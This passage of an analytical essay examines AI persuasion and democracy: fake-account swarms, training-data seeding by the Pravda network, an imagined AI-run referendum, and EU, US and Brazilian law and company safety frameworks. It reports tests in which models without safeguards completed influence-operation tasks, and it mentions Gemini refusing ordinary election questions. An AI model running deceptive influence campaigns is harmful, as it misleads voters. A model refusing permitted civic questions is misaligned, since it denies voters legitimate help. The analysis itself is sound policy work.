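People also judge a view by how many others seem to hold it. Schroeder and colleagues worry about "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that work towards a common goal with little human supervision. These accounts would keep their identities and memories over time and adapt to the replies they get. Older networks of fake accounts could often be spotted because they posted the same text at the same time, but a swarm could give each account its own style, history and schedule.

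Suppose 1,000 people post in a town's online groups and 50 of them want to postpone an election. If an operator adds 200 fake accounts that agree with them, the share of accounts supporting postponement rises from 5 percent to 21 percent (250 of 1,200). Readers may think that 250 people reached this view independently, although one operator runs 200 of the accounts. People who already wanted a postponement may become bolder, and opponents may keep quiet. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that steady doubts about courts or electoral commissions could eventually make emergency measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting its result, seem acceptable.

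The best support for this mechanism is that people became less tolerant of rule-breaking when Voelkel's treatment told them how few of their opponents favoured undemocratic acts. If correcting a false impression of other people has this effect, creating one could plausibly make us more tolerant.

There is much less evidence that an operator can create such an impression on a large scale. Schroeder and colleagues describe their predictions as conditional and acknowledge that the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. They argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators, but cheaper posts do not by themselves reach the other 99 percent. A swarm would have to win followers or get recommendation systems to promote it. Platforms have some interest in stopping it,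 because users may leave if they think they are talking to machines.

Defenders could try to run honest swarms in reply. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the two sides would be evenly matched, because outrage spreads more easily than careful argument and honest operators can't impersonate people. Swarms could also do harm without changing anyone's opinion, for example by using thousands of abusive accounts to drive a judge or local election official out of public life. Operators can also publish for chatbots instead of people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network repeats articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

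### An imagined referendum

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman combines several of these dangers in a story set in 2029. An AI system with secret backers finds widespread anxiety about immigration and the economy in a European country. It drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportations and a near-total halt to new asylum claims, then organises the collection of signatures within days. Invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for the initiative in local dialects across thousands of forums, and a fake recording of a political leader endorses it. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote and causes a constitutional crisis.

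Altman thinks citizens' initiatives, a form of direct democracy, can be "safety valves" that let people act on grievances that parties ignore. Getting one onto the ballot used to take years of organising, during which its supporters had to persuade other people and answer objections. He worries that AI could remove much of that work, and the debate that came with it.

Support of 58 percent is the least plausible part if it depends on persuasion. A campaign whose conversations were as effective as those about UBI would have to talk with 38 percent of voters (8/21) to raise support from 50 to 58 percent. That is over twenty times the reply rate to the campaign texts. People also hold firmer opinions on immigration than on UBI.

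But the AI might not need to persuade anyone. In a country where 58 percent already favour the measure and nobody has organised a vote on it, software that drafts the text and finds willing signatories would be enough to force one. Estimates of average persuasion do not measure this risk. It exists only where citizens can force a national vote, and it is smaller where a court checks proposals beforehand, as Italy's Constitutional Court does for referendums that would repeal a law. A government that had weakened its courts would have removed that protection.

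### If people stop believing anything

AI could also do harm by making people doubt true information. In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) argue that AI threatens three things democracies rely on: politicians' knowledge of what voters care about, voters' access to reliable reports of what politicians do, and the trust that both depend on. Politicians learn about voters' concerns partly from their letters, which AI can now fake in bulk. Kreps and Kriner think that believing nothing is a sensible defence against a flood of false material, and that voters who still take part will then rely more on party loyalty.

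Graham and Svolik's model of voting shows why this would help a politician who breaks democratic rules. In the earlier tax example, with candidates at 4 and 6, everyone between 5 and 6 deserts the candidate at 6 if he promises to ignore court rulings. Now suppose voters think there is only an even chance that the report of his promise is true. The expected penalty d × M falls from 4 to 2, and only people between 5 and 5.5 desert him. He loses half as many votes, although nobody has become less committed to democracy. He could create this doubt himself by calling a genuine recording a deepfake.

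Kreps and Kriner made an argument but did not measure the effect, and trust in many institutions was falling before chatbots existed. They thought opinion polls were safe from AI-generated content, at least for the time being, but Westwood's survey-answering agent has since weakened the case for that view.

The worry is common among election officials. Bode and Groome report survey data showing that officials were mainly concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated election content and its effect on public trust. The data do not show that AI has reduced trust.

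People may instead become more selective. Schroeder and colleagues note that growing doubt about unverified material could send readers back to accountable news organisations, though it could also drive conversation into private groups where people hear fewer opposing views. Believing nothing would also be a poor rule for people who ask chatbots how to vote. In one audit that Bode and Groome describe, answers about eligibility and when, where and how to vote were about 92 to 95 percent accurate, which is low enough to justify checking with an election office but too high to justify rejecting every answer.

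### Does low support multiply the effect of AI?

Support for democracy has been falling across American generations, and AI has become persuasive over the past few years. The two might simply coincide, or low support might make AI more dangerous than it would otherwise be. The difference is easiest to see in an equation:

risk = b₀ + b₁ × low support + b₂ × AI persuasion + b₃ × low support × AI persuasion

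If b₃ is zero, AI persuasion and low public support each add risk independently of the other. If b₃ is positive, AI persuasion adds more risk where support is low.

The invented percentages below give the chance of serious backsliding within ten years.

| | Without AI persuasion | With AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| High support | 2 | 3 |
| Low support, separate risks | 6 | 7 |
| Low support, risks that interact | 6 | 12 |

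In the last row AI adds 6 percentage points instead of 1, so b₃ is 5 points. If the risk in that row were 9 percent, whether there was an interaction would depend on how it was measured. AI would multiply the risk by 1.5 at both levels of support, so there would be no interaction in ratios, but it would add three times as many percentage points where support is low.

The effect of AI persuasion probably depends on how much the public already supports democracy. Someone who only mildly prefers democracy may need just one more argument to excuse a politician who ignores the courts. A leader may also be more willing to pay for such arguments when he thinks the public will accept them. But people who have already given up on democracy have no support left to lose, so AI might do the most damage where support is widespread but people have never had to defend democracy.

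The UBI experiment offers only a hint that lukewarm supporters of democracy might be somewhat easier to persuade. The overt effect was, if anything, smaller among people with stronger views, but this depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The stealth effect did not depend on how strongly people felt at the start.

Tai and colleagues cite earlier research by Qi and Shin suggesting that public support protects democracy only when people are also dissatisfied with how their government performs. If so, a chatbot could weaken resistance to backsliding by convincing committed supporters of democracy that their government is performing well.

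Researchers could test for an interaction between individuals by running the missing experiment on antidemocratic persuasion and comparing the persuasion's effects on people with high and low initial support. If 4,200 people in two groups are enough to detect a 2-point effect, detecting a 2-point difference between the effects on two halves of the sample would take about 16,800.

Testing this across countries would require comparable yearly figures on how much AI persuasion citizens encounter, and measures of support for democracy from before AI arrived. Researchers could then check whether institutions weakened more where exposure was high and earlier support was low. But chatbots spread to most democracies within a few years of each other, so comparing early and late adopters would reveal little. Countries where people distrust traditional media might also adopt chatbots faster, which would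 make it hard to separate the effects of chatbots from those of distrust.

Until someone runs such tests, the evidence shows only that the two coincide in the United States, where the generational decline began long before AI could have contributed to it.

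## Laws and company rules, and how well the evidence supports them

Lawmakers and AI companies wrote many of their rules on AI persuasion before researchers had measured much of it. Some rules restrict the model, some restrict how a message reaches voters, and others help outsiders check what chatbots tell people. Some fit the evidence better than others. They do little to stop a company from secretly slanting its own chatbot, although slanting shifted opinion more than the text campaign did in the calculations above.

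### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

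Suppose a chatbot invents a scandal about a judge, and voters then back a bill to dismiss him. The deception is obvious, but a regulator would also have to show that it changed people's decisions and that the changed votes amount to significant harm. Experiments could help show the first, but the second is a legal question. The ban also does not cover a chatbot that argues openly with accurate facts. Much of AI's persuasion seems to rely on facts, so the ban probably does not apply to most of the measured effect. Widening it to cover such arguments would be a mistake, because the law would then punish people for arguing well.

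The Act classes systems intended to influence elections, referendums or people's votes as "high-risk". Their providers will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. These rules would cover a chatbot that texts voters for a campaign, but they exempt software that voters never deal with directly, such as a campaign-planning tool.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. France is due to elect a president and Poland a parliament before then.

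| European rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement by the EU's AI Office from August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI, and labelling deepfakes | From August 2026 |
| Duties for systems intended to influence votes | Delayed to December 2027 |

The enforcement and labelling dates come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance news site. Its report, published before the amendment was adopted, said the amendment would leave both dates unchanged.

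Even when the high-risk duties apply, they will depend on a system's intended purpose. A company that offers a general assistant can truthfully say it is not meant to influence votes, so the duties will not protect someone who asks it how to vote. A campaign that repurposed the same assistant to canvass voters would take on the duties itself.

### Large models and small ones

The Act has further rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply with them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the code must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that these companies must also consider other possible harms, including harms to democratic processes. Signing is voluntary, but companies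 that don't sign may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In 2025 Meta declined to sign, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on manipulation.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this most capable class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of text. Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that the British researchers made about as persuasive as GPT-4o, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion fragments. That gives

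6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³

or about a fourteenth of the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing power. The method that made Llama persuasive relied on a second model to choose among its draft replies, which would come nowhere near that.

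The code would therefore not cover a small model set up to persuade. The ban on manipulation and the high-risk duties apply to systems of any size, so the delay to the high-risk duties matters more here than the threshold. A foreign operator running an open model on its own computers is unlikely to obey any of these rules.

### What the companies test for

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reached different conclusions about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. The first version of OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities tracked persuasion as one of four categories, but the company removed it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires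 thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it planned to rely instead on rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion could be impossible to stop or undo once it had begun. Most of the effect on opinions fades within a year, which weakens his objection, but the result of an election held in the meantime would still stand. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is a bigger problem than its test of whether harm can be remedied. A government could abolish elections without causing severe harm under that definition, as long as few people were hurt and the economy held up. OpenAI may be right that persuasion is less dangerous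 than a biological weapon, but a definition that counts only casualties and money doesn't measure the danger to democracy.

OpenAI has since returned to harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian law. The category includes election interference and efforts to "undermine democratic processes". OpenAI sets out three levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

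Monitoring is a sensible way to find networks of fake accounts, because the problem there lies in how a customer uses the model. But it is a poor substitute for measuring how persuasive a model is. The public learned from an experiment by outside researchers that one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor. OpenAI could have run a similar experiment before releasing it.

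Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a provisional threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. The company advises against very costly security for such models because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. In Costello's experiments, a second chatbot undid the damage, but the researchers supplied it within minutes, so the results only partly support the claim that society could defend itself.

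Google DeepMind has also shown that tests on people are practical. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India, in which researchers told models to manipulate people about matters such as investments and dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health topics, and success in one area did not predict success in another. A model's score on investments is therefore weak evidence of whether it could talk people out of supporting independent courts. Testing that would require an experiment on antidemocratic persuasion, and that experiment is still missing.

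King separates manipulation from rational persuasion, but a chatbot that floods someone with selected facts falls between the two. The persuasion experiments suggest that this kind of chatbot is the one to study. Other developers also test for the risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk.

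### Anthropic's changing election rules

Anthropic has relied more on rules for its customers. The framework it uses to comply with the law covers harmful manipulation, but its voluntary safety policy has no threshold for it, according to the company's summary of its commitments. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) described a complete ban on using Claude for campaigning and lobbying. The company narrowed the ban in 2025 after users complained that it also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) still prohibited deceptive uses and targeting voters.

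The latest version took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms. It drops the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). If personalisation means rewriting a message to suit each voter, the change matters little, because such tailoring adds less than half a point on average. But targeting can also mean choosing whom to contact, which gained Working America several extra votes per hundred conversations. The old ban may have been more useful against this kind of targeting than against tailored messages.

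Other parts of the policy fit observed cases better. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits concealing who sponsors a political message and sending voters mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin. It also prohibits planting misleading material for other AI systems to find, as the Pravda network appears to do. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company gathered its rules on deceptive campaigns into one section after finding that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

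How well the rules work is harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company reports that two Claude models responded appropriately to at least 99.8 percent of 600 single requests about elections, half of them harmful. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, they did so 90 and 94 percent of the time. A failure rate of 6 percent is substantial if an operator can keep trying. With twelve independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure would be

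1 − 0.94¹² = 52 percent

although Anthropic might close the account before the twelfth. The company also tested whether models could run an influence operation without human help. With safeguards, its newest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002 percent of conversations broke its election rules. The analysis covered 250,000 conversations, so at most about five broke the rules. The conversations came from Anthropic's consumer app, whereas an operator running hundreds of accounts would more likely connect its own software to the model.

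A usage policy applies to customers, so it cannot stop the company from slanting its own chatbot. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The standard policy forbids using Claude to identify content for a government to censor, but outsiders would have to see such a customer's contract to know whether it kept that ban.

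### Advertising, labels and deepfakes

Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required political advertisements to carry a label and to disclose who paid for them, how much, and which election they concern. Advertisers may target people online only with personal data that those people provided and explicitly agreed to let them use for this purpose. They may not build profiles from sensitive information such as religion or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising in the three months before an election or referendum.

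Privacy is a good reason for the limits on personal data, but preventing mass persuasion is a weaker one, for the same reason that Anthropic's old ban on targeting did little to limit tailored messages. The evidence supports the disclosure rules better. These rules let voters see who is behind a message, which a chatbot or an advertisement can otherwise hide, and they give researchers the kind of spending records they lack for AI advertisements in the United States.

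Google and Meta responded by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. This ended the use there of a method that Chen and colleagues had tested, which was to find people to talk to their chatbot through Meta ads. It also made it harder for new parties to introduce themselves, while governing parties can still get their ministers on the evening news. The withdrawal doesn't affect unpaid posts, fake accounts or influencers paid in secret. TikTok had banned political advertising years before Georgescu's supporters used the platform in Romania.

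Labelling AI respects people's right to know what they are dealing with, but it probably won't stop the persuasion. In Lin's experiments, people knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them, and many still changed their minds. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's prior consent, as other robocalls do. This rule makes it harder for callers to reach people, which was already the main obstacle to persuasion in the field experiments, so it may do more than a label would.

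More than twenty American states have passed laws on political deepfakes. Some require labels, and others ban deceptive deepfakes near an election. California went furthest in 2024, with one law that let people sue over deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with an imitation of her voice, challenged both. Judge John Mendez, who had earlier criticized the first law as too blunt, struck both down in August 2025. He ruled that the first violated the First Amendment and that the second conflicted with a federal law protecting platforms from liability for what their users post.

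Even a law that survived in court would have done little about the Talarico video, because its makers were probably in Russia. Such a law might have applied to Google and Microsoft, whose chatbots repeated the accusation, but legislators mostly wrote these laws with images and recordings in mind.

### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil gives much more power to a single body, the Superior Electoral Court, which organises elections, writes campaign rules and judges violations. In 2024 the court banned deepfakes in campaigns, required labels on other AI-generated material, and prohibited chatbots that simulate a conversation with a candidate or another real person. A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose the right to run or, if already elected, be removed from office.

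The court can also act quickly. Under a rule from 2022, it could give platforms two hours to remove material it had judged false, and one hour just before the vote. Slovakia could have used such a power in 2023, when the fake recording of Šimečka appeared two days before the election. But two hours gives the person who posted the material hardly any time to object, and the same judges decide what is false, order its removal and punish those who disobey. Brazilians have to trust the court a great deal, because a government that captured it would gain control of both the campaign and the vote count.

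### Letting outsiders check the answers

Companies can measure political slant in their own models. Anthropic gives its models requests from across the political spectrum and checks whether they respond with equal depth and care. Two models scored 95 and 96 percent in April 2026, and the company published its method and data so others could repeat the test.

A model can treat both sides equally in this sense and still be less accurate for one of them. In Lin's experiments, the models made more false claims for candidates on the right, and a test that compared only depth and tone could miss this. It would probably also miss the bias the Dutch authority found, where chatbots directed people with very different views to the same two parties. In a better audit, someone outside the company would use invented voters and complete lists of candidates, and would check factual claims.

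Auditors can find even occasional slant if they ask enough questions. If one in fifty of a chatbot's answers contains a slanted remark, an auditor who asks 150 questions has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Recognising the slant and choosing the right subject to ask about are harder. A company could also give different answers to accounts that appear to belong to auditors.

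Publishing a chatbot's standing instructions would help with some of this. xAI began publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" episode, and Anthropic publishes updates to Claude's. President Trump's 2025 order on ideological neutrality lets companies show they are open about political judgements partly by disclosing these instructions. The chatbot in the eight-week UBI experiment was biased through its instructions alone, so honest disclosure would have exposed the bias. But a company can also bias a model through post-training, which the instructions wouldn't reveal. Readers also have to trust that the published instructions are the ones in use.

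European law also gives approved researchers the right to request data from very large platforms and search engines. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law was written for social media, where posts are mostly public, and private conversations with a chatbot need stronger protection. But researchers could still learn a lot from totals. If companies had to report the number of people who asked for voting advice, rather than the share of conversations about it, the dispute over how many voters consult chatbots would be much easier to settle.

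### The case for rules on accuracy

Rules on accuracy address a harm that researchers have measured directly. Chatbots tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive, and telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But few current rules require general chatbots to be accurate. The duties for high-risk systems include accuracy, but they are delayed and will not cover ordinary assistants.

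A general duty to tell the truth about politics would require someone to decide what is true, and much of politics is arguing about that. A narrower duty would cover matters with an official answer, such as polling dates, who may vote and which candidates are on the ballot. Audits have found errors or gaps in chatbots' answers on these matters. The narrower duty would correct mistakes that can keep people from voting, but it would not stop a chatbot from misleading people with selected facts.

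### Free speech and the wrong hands

Civil libertarians object that most of these rules restrict political speech, which democracies protect most strongly. American courts also protect many false statements, because they fear that a government able to punish lies would punish its critics. Citizens also have an interest in hearing arguments, whoever or whatever produces them. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat its chatbots' output as speech.

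Strict rules may also lead companies to avoid politics altogether. In 2024 Google made Gemini refuse many questions about elections. Such refusals prevent errors but also deprive voters of tools that can help them understand a ballot measure.

This objection is strong against bans on misleading content but weaker against disclosure rules. A campaign that must name itself can still say whatever it likes. In 2010 the US Supreme Court struck down limits on spending but, in the same case, upheld disclosure requirements for political advertising by eight votes to one.

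A more serious danger is that an elected government could use the rules to weaken democracy. In 2023 Hungary's parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate foreign influence on voters, a purpose that many democracies would accept. The office then investigated the Hungarian branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, and Átlátszó, an investigative news site. A law against AI manipulation would be just as easy to misuse. Officials could accuse an opposition party's chatbot of deceiving voters and ignore the governing party's.

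The risk that a government will abuse a rule depends on how much discretion the rule gives and who enforces it. Deciding whether a message "manipulates" people takes judgement, unlike the easy check of whether it names its sponsor. In the EU, national authorities enforce the ban on manipulation in most cases, so a government that controlled its regulator could abuse the ban. The AI Office in Brussels, which supervises general-purpose models, is harder for one government to control. Independent courts could overturn an unfair decision, but a backsliding government usually attacks the courts early.

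### Spending on courts and electoral bodies instead

The money and political effort might therefore do more good if they went towards well-run counts, quick recounts and judges whom the government cannot replace. These protect an election whether the threat comes from a chatbot, a bribe or a president. The calculations above suggest that AI persuasion is most dangerous when a vote is very close, which is also when people most need to trust the count. In 2025, however, the Trump administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and ended funding for a centre that helped election offices share information about cyberattacks.

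The evidence for this alternative is not strong either. No experiment shows how much a better-funded electoral commission reduces the risk of backsliding, and the governments most likely to attack such bodies control their budgets. But some protections cost almost nothing. In December 2024 Germany wrote the number of judges on its constitutional court and their twelve-year terms into the constitution, so that a simple majority in parliament can no longer change them. Lawmakers had watched what happened to Poland's courts under Law and Justice, a party that never had the votes to amend the constitution. The German amendment would help against such a party, but not against one with two thirds of the seats, as Fidesz had in Hungary.
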